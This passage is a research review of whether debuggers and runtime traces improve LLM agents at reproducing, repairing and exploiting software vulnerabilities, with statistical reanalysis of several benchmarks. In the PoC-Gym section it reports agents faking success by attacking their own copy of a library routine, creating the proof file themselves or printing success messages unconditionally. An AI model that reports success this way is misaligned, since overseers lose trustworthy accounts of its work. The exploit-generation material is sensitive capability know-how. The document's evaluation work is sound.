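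A one-point difference does not prove that the debugger is useless. For two independent groups of 100 cases, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference between 56% and 55% is

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.138,

or about 14 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points without GDB to a gain of 13. Running the full system a second time, with no changes at all, moved the score from 56% to 52%, four times as far as removing GDB did.

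Variation on this scale is normal for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs and found that the score from a single pass through a benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between passes. The range can be wider on small sets of hard tasks. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one agent five times on the same 25 Linux tasks, and it solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13.

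The 14-point margin is wider than it needs to be because its calculation assumes that the two conditions used different vulnerabilities. Both used the same 100, some of which are easy for any agent and some hopeless. A paired analysis, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing models, matches up the two results for each vulnerability. Only the vulnerabilities where the results differ help show which condition is better.

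Across the two XHigh runs, the agent succeeded on 11 vulnerabilities only in the first and on 7 only in the second. If the runs were equally good, each of these 18 successes would be equally likely to come from either run, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur 48% of the time (exact McNemar test). The paired standard error is √(18 − 4²/100) / 100, or 4.2 points, which gives a margin of about 8 points instead of 14.

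Pu and colleagues published the same counts for removing commit messages but not for removing GDB. The intervals below follow from their figures.

| Change from the first run | Succeeded only before | Succeeded only after | Points lost | Unpaired 95% interval | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XHigh, run again | 11 | 7 | 4 | −10 to 18 | −4 to 12 |
| XHigh, no commit messages | 23 | 6 | 17 | 3 to 31 | 7 to 27 |
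| Medium, no commit messages | 18 | 7 | 11 | −3 to 25 | 1 to 21 |
| XHigh, no GDB | not published | not published | 1 | −13 to 15 | unknown |

For Medium, the paired interval narrowly excludes the possibility that commit messages made no difference, but the unpaired interval does not.

If removing GDB changed about as many individual results as rerunning the agent does, the paired interval would run from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of about 9. That would rule out the kind of effect that seemed likely after Project Naptime, but the experiment could still miss a useful five-point benefit. An experiment with this much random variation would need roughly 560 vulnerabilities to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect.

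Repeated runs also increase precision. In an example with 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4% for a paired comparison, which falls to between 1% and 2% when results are averaged over several runs. Repeated runs would also show whether GDB helps on some vulnerabilities and hurts on others, which can't be seen from the total of 55 successes.

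For these reasons, the logs are better evidence than the scores. They show that agents often used GDB but seldom learned anything from it that changed their plans.

### Two hundred repairs

Sun and colleagues found the contrary result with DebugHarness, an agent that repairs vulnerabilities. In April 2026, they tested it on 200 real vulnerabilities from 29 C and C++ projects. For each one, the agent received the source code, an input that triggers the crash and a sanitizer report. A repair counted as successful if the program compiled, the input no longer crashed it and the project's own tests passed.

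The full version had GDB, the heap viewer pwndbg and the record-and-replay tool rr. The researchers then tested a version with GDB alone and another with no debugger.

| Tools | Repaired | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GDB, pwndbg and rr | 179 of 200 | 89.5% |
| GDB only | 164 of 200 | 82.0% |
| No debugger | 154 of 200 | 77.0% |

All three versions used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. The full version did even better with Gemini 3 Flash (92.5%) and GLM-5 (94.5%), but Sun and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with either model, so it is unknown whether their results would have dropped as much.

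The gap of 12.5 points between the full version and the one without a debugger is too large to be explained by chance. Sun and colleagues used a test that assumes the two versions worked on different bugs, when they worked on the same ones, but the correct test would almost certainly lead to the same conclusion. The full version failed on 21 bugs, so the version without a debugger can have repaired at most 21 bugs that the full version did not. Even then, the full version would have repaired 46 bugs that the other did not, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about three times in a thousand.

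The evidence for GDB alone is much weaker. GDB accounts for the 5 points between 77.0% and 82.0%, and the unpaired interval for that difference runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 13. The other 7.5 points came with pwndbg and rr, which K-REPRO's agents did not have.

The benefit also varied with the type of bug. Without the extra tools, the success rate fell from 90.8% to 70.8% on null-pointer errors, where a program tries to use a pointer that leads nowhere. It fell from 86.7% to 70.6% on use-after-free errors, from 66.7% to 53.3% on memory leaks and from 92.9% to 84.7% on heap overflows. It hardly changed on stack overflows, probably because the sanitizer report already points close to the mistake.

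These figures almost certainly describe the version with no debugger, though the paper is unclear about which of the two reduced versions it means. The null-pointer percentages fit a group of 65 bugs in which the reduced version lost 13 repairs, and the heap-overflow percentages fit a loss of seven or eight more. That makes at least 20 lost repairs, but the GDB-only version lost only 15 overall, while the version with no debugger lost 25. The use-after-free figures need some caution because 86.7% fits 13 bugs out of 15, 70.6% fits 12 out of 17, and no group of a plausible size gives both.

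Sun and colleagues conclude that debugging helps most with errors involving an object's lifetime, such as use-after-free. But null-pointer errors had the larger drop and made up about half of the lost repairs. This makes sense because a crash report often doesn't show where the pointer became null, as in the mruby example.

### When a debugger misleads

The version without a debugger repaired five bugs that no other version repaired. For most of these bugs, the compiler had optimised the program so heavily that the debugger's information was inaccurate or missing, which Sun and colleagues think led the agent to a wrong repair.

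An agent can also misread accurate information. *Agent That Debugs* (2025) describes a GPT-4o repair agent that set a breakpoint on a line that runs several times. The program stopped there on the first pass but crashed on a later one. The values did not match what the agent expected, so it concluded that the program had never set a variable, and its repair failed.

Part of the apparent harm may be chance, however. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) tested agents on 500 ordinary bugs in Python projects. One agent had a command shell, and the other had Python's debugger, pdb, instead. In any single pair of runs, each agent fixed some bugs that the other missed, as though the two tools suited different problems. Most of this pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled three runs of each. With the open-weight model Nemotron-3-Ultra, two attempts with the shell together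 fixed 62.7% of the bugs, while one attempt with each tool together fixed 60.3%.

### Why the two results differ

The scores conflict less than they appear to. The interval for K-REPRO extends to a loss of 15 points, so it includes the 12.5 points that DebugHarness lost. The closest like-for-like comparison, GDB alone against no debugger, shows a difference of 5 points in one study and 1 in the other. Random variation could easily explain the gap between the two studies, but the experiments also differed in several ways that might have produced a real one.

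The most obvious difference is the task. In DebugHarness, the agent starts with an input that crashes the program, so it has a faulty run to examine and a corrupted value to trace. In K-REPRO, the agent starts with a patch, which shows where the flaw is, and finishes when it triggers the first crash. Until then it has no faulty run to examine, and a debugger can do little more than confirm that the agent's program is reaching the right code.

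But runtime information can also help an agent find a triggering input. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) tested a system, PAGENT, on this task with two DeepSeek models. Without its dynamic analysis, which studies the program as it runs, PAGENT found about 25% fewer triggering inputs with one model and 42% fewer with the other. PAGENT's analysis is a separate component, so the benefit may depend more on who operates the tool than on the task. This distinction also matters for structured traces.

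Another possibility is that K-REPRO's agents could already see enough without GDB. They could read the kernel's messages and the output of their own programs, and in 31 cases XHigh consulted files that show the kernel's current state. Crash reports cannot be the main reason, because in K-REPRO a crash report normally arrives at the moment the agent succeeds, too late to help, and DebugHarness supplied crash reports to all three versions.

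The Python experiment supports this explanation. Magnuson and colleagues found that adding pdb to an agent that already had a shell did not improve its score, presumably because the agent could already print any value. Replacing the shell with pdb lowered the score from 56.7% to 49.6% with Nemotron and to 40.3% with GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the bugs in the experiment needed only small repairs, so the finding may not apply to corrupted memory, which print statements can disturb or miss.

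Bug type does not explain the disagreement in any simple way. K-REPRO's set of 100 vulnerabilities contained 82 use-after-free and double-free errors (a double free releases the same memory twice). If the repair results applied here, K-REPRO's results should have been much worse without GDB. But 24 of the 100 vulnerabilities were race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap at the right moment. XHigh triggered 29% of these and 64% of the rest. A debugger does not make the two operations overlap, though it can show that they failed to.

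DebugHarness and K-REPRO also gave the model different guidance. DebugHarness reads the type of error from the crash report and gives the model instructions for that type, such as to run backwards and find where a length first exceeded its limit. K-REPRO gave general advice about testing hypotheses. Better instructions could make a debugger more useful, but they also help without one. DebugHarness with no debugger repaired 77.0% of its bugs, while PatchAgent, the earlier system on which it builds, repaired 57.5% of a sample of 80 with the same model. The instructions may also have inflated the debugger's measured benefit. The published template refers to rr by name, and if Sun and colleagues kept that advice in the version without a debugger, the model could not have followed some of it.

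Finally, K-REPRO used OpenAI's coding models, while the repair ablation used DeepSeek-V3.2. A stronger model might work out from the source code what a weaker one has to look up. The comparison within K-REPRO gives this idea little support, because Medium solved fewer cases than XHigh but did no worse without GDB than with it.

No single experiment varied these factors separately. The most plausible explanation is that both the task and the tools matter, and that a debugger helps most when the agent already has a failing run and can trace the damage back through it. If so, the repair results may be the better guide to the later stages of an exploit, which also begin with a triggering input and depend on what the error did to memory. The analogy is imperfect because a repair agent looks for the cause of the damage, while an attacker wants to know what the damage makes possible.

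### Experiments closer to a full exploit

Neither study measured a complete exploit chain. K-REPRO stops at the triggering input, and DebugHarness uses such an input to write a repair. An agent could do well at both tasks and still fail to leak an address or build a primitive, which is where agents in the competition challenges and ExploitBench most often got stuck.

Some experiments do score those later stages, but they don't take the debugger away. Wijayadi and colleagues count working exploits in CyberBinGym, and the ablations they describe vary the description of the flaw, the model's reasoning and access to the repaired program. Jang and colleagues grade kernel primitives, such as an address leak or a write to a chosen location. All their agents had a debugger, and the successful ones used its output, compiler errors and crashes to test guesses about where objects lay in memory. This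 suggests that the debugger played a larger role there than GDB did in K-REPRO, but the study had no agents without one for comparison, so it can't show that the agents needed it.

Jang and colleagues' benchmark shows how a suitable experiment could work. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, with the same debugger and the same 25 Linux tasks, and gave it a triggering input for each task. The model solved 19 tasks under Claude Code and 10 under OpenCode. It solved eleven tasks under only one harness, ten of them under Claude Code. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. A paired comparison of agents with and without GDB could detect an effect of that size with a similar number of tasks, although a smaller effect would need hundreds.

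*A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) tested VulnSage, an agent that writes exploits, without the runtime trace that normally shows the model which path the program took during each failed attempt. VulnSage's success rate fell, but by less than when the researchers removed the detailed description of the flaw or the agents that revise failed attempts. The model still received compiler and runtime errors, which apparently gave it some of the same information. VulnSage starts from a known route by which an attacker's data reaches the flaw, so the experiment does not test whether a trace helps an agent find addresses or build primitives.

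Evidence from whole competition challenges is also indirect. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) examined logs of earlier agents' attempts and found that many failures were due to missing tools or Python libraries, and that agents that had written complete scripts often could not debug them. Those scripts were the agents' own programs, so the logs do not show whether a debugger attached to the target would have helped.

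## Do structured traces help more than a raw debugger?

The agents in K-REPRO and DebugHarness issued their own debugger commands, while PAGENT's agent received a finished report after each failed attempt. The form of runtime information affects how much an agent has to read, how many mistakes it can make while getting the information, and whether it can follow up on what it finds. In one experiment on Python bugs, a model did far worse with direct control of a debugger than with no debugger. It did best when a layer of software sat between it and the debugger.

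### Four forms of runtime information

The simplest form of runtime feedback is a pass or fail signal, such as a crash or a failed test, usually with an error message. It is short and the agent needs no special skill to read it, but it shows only how the run ended.

A recorded trace lists events from the run, such as the functions the program entered or the values its variables held. Software collects the trace without the agent's help, so the agent can't issue an invalid command or lose track of where it is in the program. But someone has to choose in advance what to record. A sparse trace may omit a value the agent needs, and a full one may run to thousands of lines.

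A raw interactive debugger leaves that choice to the agent, but each command depends on the state left by earlier commands. After a crash, for example, Python's debugger, pdb, enters a mode where the user can inspect what remains of the program but can't set a breakpoint and continue. An agent that loses track of the debugger's state may break the session and have to start again.

Debugger sessions also use a lot of context, the text a model takes in at each turn. If an agent issues 30 commands and each returns 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the output totals 15,000 tokens. But the harness normally sends the whole history back to the model after every command, so the model processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 232,500 tokens of debugger output. If the same 15,000 tokens arrived as a single trace and the model answered in one turn, it would process them only once.

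*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) measured this overhead on short Python programs with one faulty line each. When agents were given a debugger and a tool for running test scripts, and told to gather runtime evidence, they used 14.7 to 27 times as many tokens as they did with source code alone. The bill was only 3.4 to 5 times as high, probably because providers charge less for text a model has already processed.

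The remaining form places software between the agent and the debugger to check the agent's commands and condense the output. The agent can still choose what to look at, and the software shows it where the program has stopped. However, someone has to build this layer, and it may filter out a detail the agent needs.

### A debugger that made the model worse

*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these forms on faulty Python programs that Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-Max had written. Of these programs, 607 came from BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, and 151 from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Max also tried to repair the programs. Every method allowed up to five attempts.

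InspectCoder uses one agent to diagnose the bug and another to repair it. The diagnosing agent can set a breakpoint, continue or restart the program, and run Python code inside the paused program. A layer called InspectWare translates these actions into pdb commands. It tracks the session's state, rejects commands invalid in that state, and removes each breakpoint once the program has stopped there. It also trims the output and shows the agent the current line, the chain of function calls and the active breakpoints.

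The table gives the share of bugs repaired.

| What the model had | BigCodeBench (607) | LiveCodeBench (151) |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Test result, with an instruction to explain the code line by line | 57.0% | 5.3% |
| Recorded trace of variables at each block of code | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Raw debugger | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| Debugger output invented by a model | 58.9% | 8.0% |
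| Debugger behind InspectWare | 67.9% | 12.6% |

The repair rate on BigCodeBench fell from 67.9% to 25.7% when InspectWare was removed. It was 58.9% when a language model made up plausible debugger output in place of a real debugger. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model issuing commands that were invalid in the current state, such as setting breakpoints after a crash, which corrupted the session, and to the debugger's long, specialised output, which confused the model.

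The paper's text gives the gain from InspectWare as only 5.4 points, but the table supports the larger figure. A repair rate of 25.7% means 156 repaired programs, or 13.7% of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, and the table lists the same increase in the share of all tasks solved. A more serious concern is that Wang and colleagues describe the raw debugger as something they tried early in development, so the agent's instructions may also have improved by the time they tested the full system.

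The result may also apply only to older models. Daxerer and colleagues note that direct access to pdb in the debug-gym experiments lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of several reasoning models.

The gap between the mediated debugger and the recorded trace is much smaller. On BigCodeBench the debugger was ahead by 3.3 points, with an unpaired 95% interval from about 2 points behind to 9 points ahead. But Wang and colleagues repeated the LiveCodeBench test with three other models, and the debugger was ahead with all four, repairing between 2 and 7 points more of the bugs than the trace did.

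Much of that advantage may come from being able to change a value and see what happens, which a trace doesn't allow. In one case, a program crashed while converting a list of numbers. The agent paused it, found that the numbers were nested one level too deep, flattened them inside the paused program and let it continue. The program finished normally, so the agent knew its repair would work before writing it. When Wang and colleagues removed the instructions and examples for this kind of test, the rate on BigCodeBench fell to 63.9%, slightly below the recorded trace's rate. On LiveCodeBench it fell only to 11.3%, still above the trace's.

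An exploit developer could use the same technique to check whether a particular corrupted value would redirect the program. But the developer must then produce that value through the program's ordinary input, which K-REPRO's agents skipped when they crashed the kernel from the debugger.

DebugHarness also puts software between the model and GDB. According to Daxerer and colleagues, its scripts condense the debugger's output. Its 5-point gain from GDB alone may therefore be weak evidence of how much a model would gain from typing raw GDB commands.

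### How much a trace adds to an error message

*TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested recorded traces more directly, again on ordinary Python code. When a program fails its tests, one agent inserts print statements around the code that seems relevant. A second agent reads the resulting trace, diagnoses the fault and suggests where to look next, and a third writes the repair. This keeps the trace selective without requiring any agent to operate a debugger.

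With Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigCodeBench, the full system solved 89.0% of tasks. Without the print statements it solved 78.5%, a loss of about 120 of the 1,140 tasks. When Huang and colleagues also removed the diagnosing agent, so that only test failures and error messages guided the repairs, it solved 75.1%. With no repair attempts it solved 53.8%. Repeated attempts with ordinary error messages thus account for about 21 points of the improvement, and the traces for about 10.

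Print statements are safer to insert in Python than in a C program with a memory error, where they can change the memory layout. Huang and colleagues found that the added statements left the program's behaviour unchanged more than 99% of the time.

### Traces for triggering inputs

A vulnerability trace can be dynamic or static. A dynamic trace records what the program did with one input. A static trace is a predicted route by which an attacker's data could reach a dangerous operation, found by analysing the code without running it. The prediction may be wrong, or no real input may be able to follow the route.

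*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* describes PAGENT, a system that uses both static and dynamic analysis. Its static report names the suspected flaw and a chain of function calls that leads to it. After each failed input, a dynamic report shows how long the program ran and what percentage of each function it executed. The paper tests PAGENT on 203 memory and arithmetic errors in ten C and C++ projects. About half of the errors are in binutils, a collection of tools for compiled programs.

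In one case, the two reports complemented each other. The flaw was in binutils' code for reading one processor family's instructions. The static report gave a correct route to the flaw, but the agent's inputs selected a related processor family, whose code is in a different file. The dynamic report showed, with a few percentages, that the intended file had barely run, and the agent corrected its input. A line-by-line debugger session could have revealed the same mistake, but the agent didn't need one.

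The researchers conclude that the static and dynamic parts contributed almost equally. They credit the static part with increases of 133% and 58% over an agent with no guidance. The 133% increase is doubtful because elsewhere the paper reports almost the same gain, 132%, from both parts together. It is also unclear whether the agent without dynamic analysis still learned that an input had failed to crash the program, so the benefit of the dynamic part may not come from the coverage figures alone.

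A report like this can also steer the agent towards whatever the report measures. PAGENT's agent often tried to execute as much code as possible, including code unrelated to the assigned flaw. Some of its inputs crashed even the repaired version of the program, either because the repair was incomplete or because the agent had found a different flaw.

### Apparent successes in Java

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested static traces on 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. The agent had to write a small program that used the vulnerable library and demonstrated the flaw. It was given the source code and a description of the vulnerability, either with or without a static trace. In the setting with traces, the researchers ran the agent separately on up to five candidate traces for each vulnerability.

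Without a trace, an attempt counted as an apparent success if the agent's program finished normally and printed a success message. With a trace, the program also had to reach the end of the predicted route. The researchers then used a dynamic trace to check every apparent success against the known location of the flaw. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 20.

| Agent | No trace: apparent | No trace: reached the flaw | Static traces: apparent | Static traces: reached the flaw |
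|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Codex with gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 52 | 22 | 31 | 21 |

The static traces removed many false successes but did not help the agents reach more flaws. The agents reached 21 flaws with traces and 22 without, even though they made more than four times as many runs with traces. Of 338 runs, 116 appeared to succeed, but 51 of those failed the later check.

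Even the fall in false successes may not be due to the information in the traces. Gezgin and colleagues point out that they made the test for success stricter at the same time, which could have caused the fall by itself.

The false successes show that a passing test is weak evidence when the agent writes the test. In one case, the flaw was in a library's routine for unpacking archives. The agent wrote its own flawed copy of the routine, attacked the copy and reported success without calling the library's version. In other cases, the agent's program created the file that was supposed to prove the attack, or printed the success message whether or not the attack worked. A record of which library code had run was enough to catch these cases.

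A wrong static trace caused a different kind of error with another archive vulnerability. The selected route led through unrelated code for handling Java packages, and the agent had to reach the end of that route to pass, so it worked on the wrong part of the project. Dynamic traces can't go wrong in this way, but they describe only inputs the agent has already tried. Reaching the right code is also weaker evidence than a working exploit, because harmless input may pass through the same lines.

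### Traces for exploits

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* tests dynamic traces more cleanly, because it removes only the trace from its system, VulnSage. The agent keeps its error messages and the static route to a dangerous operation, such as running a system command.

On SecBench.js, a set of 475 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, the number of exploits fell 15%, from 242 to 206. The share of vulnerabilities exploited fell by 7.6 percentage points, more than the unpaired margin of error of about 6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

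The count fell similarly in two larger tests, from 519 to 417 in JavaScript packages and from 153 to 121 in Java packages. The paper calls these exploits too, but the starting totals match its counts of programs that only showed a suspicious route could run. The researchers confirmed just 149 of the 519 and 34 of the 153 as exploits of real vulnerabilities. These two tests show that traces help an agent reach a dangerous operation, but give less evidence about whether they help it cause a breach.

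*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) made a much more drastic change by removing execution altogether. The full system plans an attack, runs each step in an isolated environment and revises the plan based on the result. The table shows the effect of removing execution, and of removing only the agent that checks each command before it runs.

| Benchmark | Full system | No command check | No execution |
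|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (competition challenges) | 59.1% | 52.3% | 17.5% |
| BountyBench (exploits for real systems) | 60.0% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| CyberGym (triggering inputs for real software) | 31.5% | 28.3% | 14.3% |

Without execution, the system lost between 55% and 79% of its successes. The agents also lost error messages, command output and any sign of whether an attack had worked, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of traces alone. The contrast with VulnSage's 15% suggests that much of the value of running a program comes from these basic signals, and that a detailed trace adds less. TraceCoder's results fit this pattern, although the three experiments used different tasks and models.

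The command check does part of what InspectWare does for a debugger. It checks for malformed commands, missing files and actions that don't match the agent's stated goal. Removing it lowered the BountyBench score by 17.5 percentage points. All the BountyBench percentages He and colleagues report are consistent with a set of 40 tasks, so the drop would be seven exploits.

He et al. did not score address leaks or primitives separately, so their results, like VulnSage's, do not show whether traces would help at the stages where the agents in ExploitBench got stuck.

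### Debuggers that agents leave unused

Daxerer and colleagues gave agents an interactive debugger and a simple tool that ran a script and returned its output, then measured how often the agents chose the debugger. When the debugger was optional, the three models used it in 0.2% to 6.2% of runs on programs that the researchers had rewritten to look unfamiliar. The models usually ran a script or answered from the source code instead. When told to gather runtime evidence, they used the debugger in 42% to 100% of runs.

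This choice made sense for programs of a few dozen lines, where a script can print any value, but it would be less suitable for a damaged heap, which a script that only calls the program can't display. If an experiment makes the debugger optional, the score may reflect the agent's habits more than the debugger's usefulness.

These habits may come partly from a lack of practice. Wang and colleagues argue that language models have seen few examples of agents operating debuggers, and they gave their agents worked examples to copy. Another option is to train models on successful attacks. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, built 658 competition challenges for this purpose. Their agents worked in EnIGMA+, the harness with dedicated debugger commands, which also shortens long outputs so they don't fill the model's context.

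Many early attempts stalled, some because the agent never found the right tools. Zhuo and colleagues then added published solutions as hints and collected 486 successful runs. They removed the hints and trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on those runs. The trained models scored up to 9.9 points higher than strong baselines on three other sets of challenges. Better use of the debugger may have contributed little to the gain, because the training covered everything the agents did in those runs and cryptography puzzles were the largest group of solved challenges.

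### System calls and heap layout

None of these experiments tested a system-call trace or a view of the heap separately. DebugHarness came closest, but it added the heap viewer pwndbg and the replay tool rr together, so we can't tell how much of the gain over GDB alone came from each. CyberBinGym gave its agents strace and ExploitBench gave its agents pwndbg, but neither had a comparison group without the tool.

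Results for debuggers and variable traces are weak evidence about system-call traces, because these tools show different things. A system-call trace needs no interactive session, and an agent could probably read it more easily than a full variable trace because it omits the program's internal steps. But it would not have caught all of PoC-Gym's false successes. The agent's test program and the Java library ran in the same process, so a basic list of system calls would show that a file had been created, but not whether the test program or the library had created it.

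A heap view is closer to a debugger command because it shows the heap at one moment, which the agent has to choose, for example just after the program releases an object. Condensing the view is also riskier than condensing the output of a Python debugger. The size of one neighbouring object or the order of two free pieces of memory can decide whether the next step of a heap exploit works, and a filter built to remove clutter could easily remove those details.

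## Do stronger models still need a debugger?

Debuggers may matter less as models improve, because a model that can work out from source code what a program will do has less reason to watch it run. In that case, the gains that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5-Max got from runtime information may already be out of date. But stronger models may also get more out of a debugger, because operating one and interpreting its output takes skill. Experiments on ordinary bugs give some support to both ideas. Exploits complicate the question because they depend on some facts that no model can get by reading source code.

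### How well models predict a run

In CRUXEval, a test from 2024, models predict the output of Python functions 3 to 13 lines long. According to Daxerer and colleagues, earlier models got 46% to 81% of the answers right, while recent reasoning models get 93% to 98%. An agent that can run code doesn't need to predict the output. In a pilot described in *Codoku* (2026), an agent using the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes.

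Prediction gets harder in longer runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests models without tools on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case has four questions. In two, the model predicts the program's final output, once for an input that gives a short run and once for an input that gives a longer one. In the other two, it predicts the values of certain variables in the longer run, at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ends. In one case, the loop repeats 5 times in the short run and 1,002 times in the long run, and the model has to give the values of three variables after 501 passes.

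The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, got 93.0% of the short runs and 77.0% of the long runs right. It got 65.5% of the questions about values inside the loop right and 63.5% of those about values after it. With reasoning set to the minimum, it scored 46.2% on the short runs and under 8% inside the loop. The questions differ in more than length, since a new input can send the program down a different path. A debugger can answer the questions about values inside and after the loop by stopping the program at that point and printing the values. On one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, the best performer answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and none of the 60 about intermediate values.

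### Larger gains for reasoning models

*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on about 300 real bugs from popular Python projects. The first could read files, rewrite code and run the tests. The second also had Python's debugger, pdb, from the start, and the third got pdb only after five repair attempts. Every agent had up to 50 steps and ten rewrites. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed, averaged over three runs.

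| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| o3-mini | 8.5 | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| o1-preview | 10.7 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 | 48.4 | 52.1 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that early access to the debugger can harm weaker models and helps stronger ones. The evidence of harm is weak. They count Llama among the harmed models, but its score rose. GPT-4o lost 1.9 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.4 points across its runs without a debugger, and it gained 4.5 points when it got the debugger later. The gains for the three strongest models are much too large to attribute to variation between runs.

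But those gains probably overstate what the debugger itself contributed. The agent without pdb had no command shell either, so it could print a value only by editing the program, which used up one of its ten rewrites. With pdb, it could run any Python expression. Its instructions also changed, telling it to investigate with the debugger before proposing a repair. That instruction may have mattered a good deal for o1-preview, which did worse than GPT-4o when neither had a debugger, even though it was well ahead on short programming exercises (90.5% against 76.4%). Without the debugger, most models relied heavily on the rewrite command and explored little. In Magnuson and colleagues' experiment, where the agent already had a shell, adding pdb raised the score by less than 1.5 points.

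### Models with almost nothing left to gain

In October 2026, Daxerer and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether newer models still benefit. They took 144 correct solutions to exercises from the website LeetCode and changed one expression in each to introduce a fault, for example by swapping a plus for a minus. They did this with up to five types of fault per solution, which gave 610 faulty programs. They then rewrote each program in up to five ways that left its behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables, adding code that does nothing or restructuring loops, which produced 3,022 less familiar versions.

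The agent received the program and a description of its intended behavior, and had to name the faulty line. Most earlier experiments scored complete repairs, so a model could find the fault and still fail by writing a bad fix. Three models made 65,376 runs in total: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, its cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and Qwen 3.8, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The table covers the rewritten programs.

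| | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen 3.8 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults located without tools | 96.7% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| With optional tools | 98.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| When told to use the tools | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Runs that opened the debugger when it was optional | 0.3% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Tokens when told to use the tools, relative to no tools | 27.0 times | 14.7 times | 18.4 times |

Telling the agents to use the tools added 2.1 points for Luna and 1.3 for Qwen (before rounding), removing about three fifths of their remaining errors, but Sol gained nothing. When the tools were optional, Luna still gained 1.5 points and Qwen kept nearly all of its gain, although both usually ran a short script or just read the code. Nearly half of Luna's gain with optional tools came from runs in which it called no tool, so runtime information can't explain all of that gain.

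The improvements came mainly on programs that were misleading to read. Some of the rewritten programs contained conditions with a double negation, which look suspicious but work correctly. On the two kinds of rewriting that added these conditions, Luna blamed one of them in 71% of its new errors. Running the program shows that the condition is harmless, and encouraging Luna to debug raised its accuracy on the two kinds by 3.1 and 4.4 points.

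For this task, a better model was a good substitute for a debugger. Sol without tools was more accurate than either of the other models with tools, and it took 5 seconds per run, compared with 47 for Luna with tools. Luna was still cheaper, at $1.60 per thousand runs compared with $3.41 for Sol.

The experiment doesn't isolate the debugger's effect, because every group of agents that could run scripts also had a debugger. Sol's result is also hard to interpret, because Sol already finds 99.9% of faults and a debugger could add at most 0.1 percentage points.

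An earlier experiment from Daxerer's 2026 master's thesis, summarised by Daxerer and colleagues, left more room for improvement. The models had to repair bugs in 16 LeetCode programs deliberately made hard to read. Optional runtime tools raised Qwen 3.6's score from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%. GPT-5.4 could have gained almost nine points, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain its small improvement. Either its remaining errors had little to do with missing runtime information, or it used the tools poorly. With so few programs, a handful could also account for the difference between the two models.

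### Does the benefit rise before it falls?

Both ideas could be right. Suppose a task depends on one fact about the running program. The model infers the fact from the code with probability p. When it can't, it gets the fact from a debugger with probability u. The debugger then raises the success rate by (1 − p) × u. A stronger model needs the debugger less often (higher p) but uses it more successfully (higher u). The figures below are invented.

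| Model | Infers the fact (p) | Gets it from the debugger (u) | Gain if the fact can be inferred | Gain if it cannot (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 10% | 6 points | 10 points |
| Middling | 70% | 60% | 18 points | 60 points |
| Strong | 98% | 95% | 2 points | 95 points |

As models get stronger, the benefit of a debugger rises and then falls for facts that can be inferred, but only rises for facts that can't. The formula leaves out the harm a debugger can do when a model misreads its output, which would lower the weak model's gain further, perhaps below zero.

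There is fair evidence that models differ in u. Nemotron and GPT-OSS fixed the same share of bugs with a shell, but when Magnuson and colleagues replaced the shell with pdb, Nemotron's share was nine points higher than GPT-OSS's. In early trials, agents with pdb often edited the code without looking at the program's state, so the researchers locked the editing tool until the agent had run one debugger command. They also cite SWE-PDB, a study in which training models to use the debugger improved both their use of it and their repair rates, so u may depend on practice as well as general ability.

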